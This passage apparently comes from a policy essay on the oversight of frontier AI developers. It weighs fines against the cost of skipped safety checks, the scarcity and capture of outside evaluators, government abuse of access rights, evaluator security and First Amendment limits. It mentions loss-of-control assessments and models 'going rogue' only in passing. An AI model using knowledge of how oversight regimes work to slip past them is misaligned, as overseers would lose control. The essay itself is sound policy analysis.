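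Charnock and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which pressure to publish discourages companies from examining their own practices too closely. They suggest that keeping reviews confidential would make companies less averse to scrutiny. Confidentiality would remove some of the embarrassment, but the company would still save $300,000 by not examining its practices.

Lawmakers could instead require the check and a record of each result. With a $20 million fine for skipping it, the company would save money by complying if the overseer had more than a 1.5% chance of noticing the omission. With a $1 million fine, that chance would have to exceed 30%. Both seem achievable, because an overseer can spot a skipped check by asking for the record, whereas finding the underlying error might take weeks. ARI proposes that each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework.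 That officer could sign the records.

Real companies also consider things this arithmetic leaves out. They want to find faults that might ruin an expensive model, and they know that staff may talk. A regulator might also count one false statement as several violations if a company repeats it in every quarterly summary. But if a company feared that a report would lead to a halt of several months, it would expect honesty to cost far more than $2 million, and the fines in the table would do little to persuade it to report.

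### Objections to outside checking

Very few people can read a frontier company's training code and spot a misplaced reward, and the companies pay well to hire them. The Carnegie report on SB 53 (Ziosi et al.) illustrates how small the field is. Two of its writers left for Anthropic and California's emergency office, and an adviser has since moved to OpenAI.

ARI thinks the government can keep enough deep expertise, but probably not enough people to examine every company and every risk continuously. ARI would therefore let accredited private organisations eventually share the work. Money for such organisations is growing. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It would also help to use checks that need less expertise, such as comparing the models running on a company's computers with those listed in its last notice.

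Capture is harder to deal with. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with it. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says evaluators need independence, including having no financial or operational dependence on the company, a standard that is hard to reconcile with its choice of Accenture.

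Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is in a similar position at OpenAI. Its assessments will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. METR is in a better position because, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains, it accepts no payment for its assessments. It still relies on companies for access and for free use of their models, and a company could withdraw both after a harsh report.

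ARI's answer is to have two accredited evaluators for each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. A lenient evaluator would then risk being contradicted by a stricter one. The government would also keep doing some of the examinations itself so it could judge the evaluators' work. This would reduce the problem, but government examiners can be captured too. ARI's model is the standing team of supervisors that the Federal Reserve assigns to each of the largest banks. People who work alongside a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions or hope to be hired by the company, so an AI overseer should probably rotate its examiners.

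Some critics may worry less about officials being too friendly to companies than about their having too much power. ARI itself complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. An administration with a right to inspect logs and question staff could use it to harass a company that had criticised it, or pass what it learned to a favoured rival. That risk is the best argument for keeping access rights narrow. The law could require officials to state in writing which notice they are checking, limit them to relevant records, and let the company challenge the request in court. A hostile government might ignore those limits, but the company could then take a specific breach to a judge, which is difficult when officials never state their criteria.

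Private evaluators could hold sensitive evidence and tell the government only whether a notice is accurate. They would need good security. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Checking need not delay research as much as companies may fear. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic overlapped with the completion of two of the three unreleased models, so the investigation evidently did not stop training. It did take up staff time, which would be a greater burden for a small company than for Anthropic. The overlap is also a little worrying, because Anthropic was producing new models faster than outsiders could finish writing about the old ones.

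American companies might also challenge a duty to notify by citing the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. A requirement to report facts confidentially, such as which agents can merge code, seems easier to defend than a requirement to publish an opinion about how dangerous a model is. To avoid a challenge, lawmakers could ask companies mainly for facts that an inspector can verify, and leave the inspector to judge the danger.
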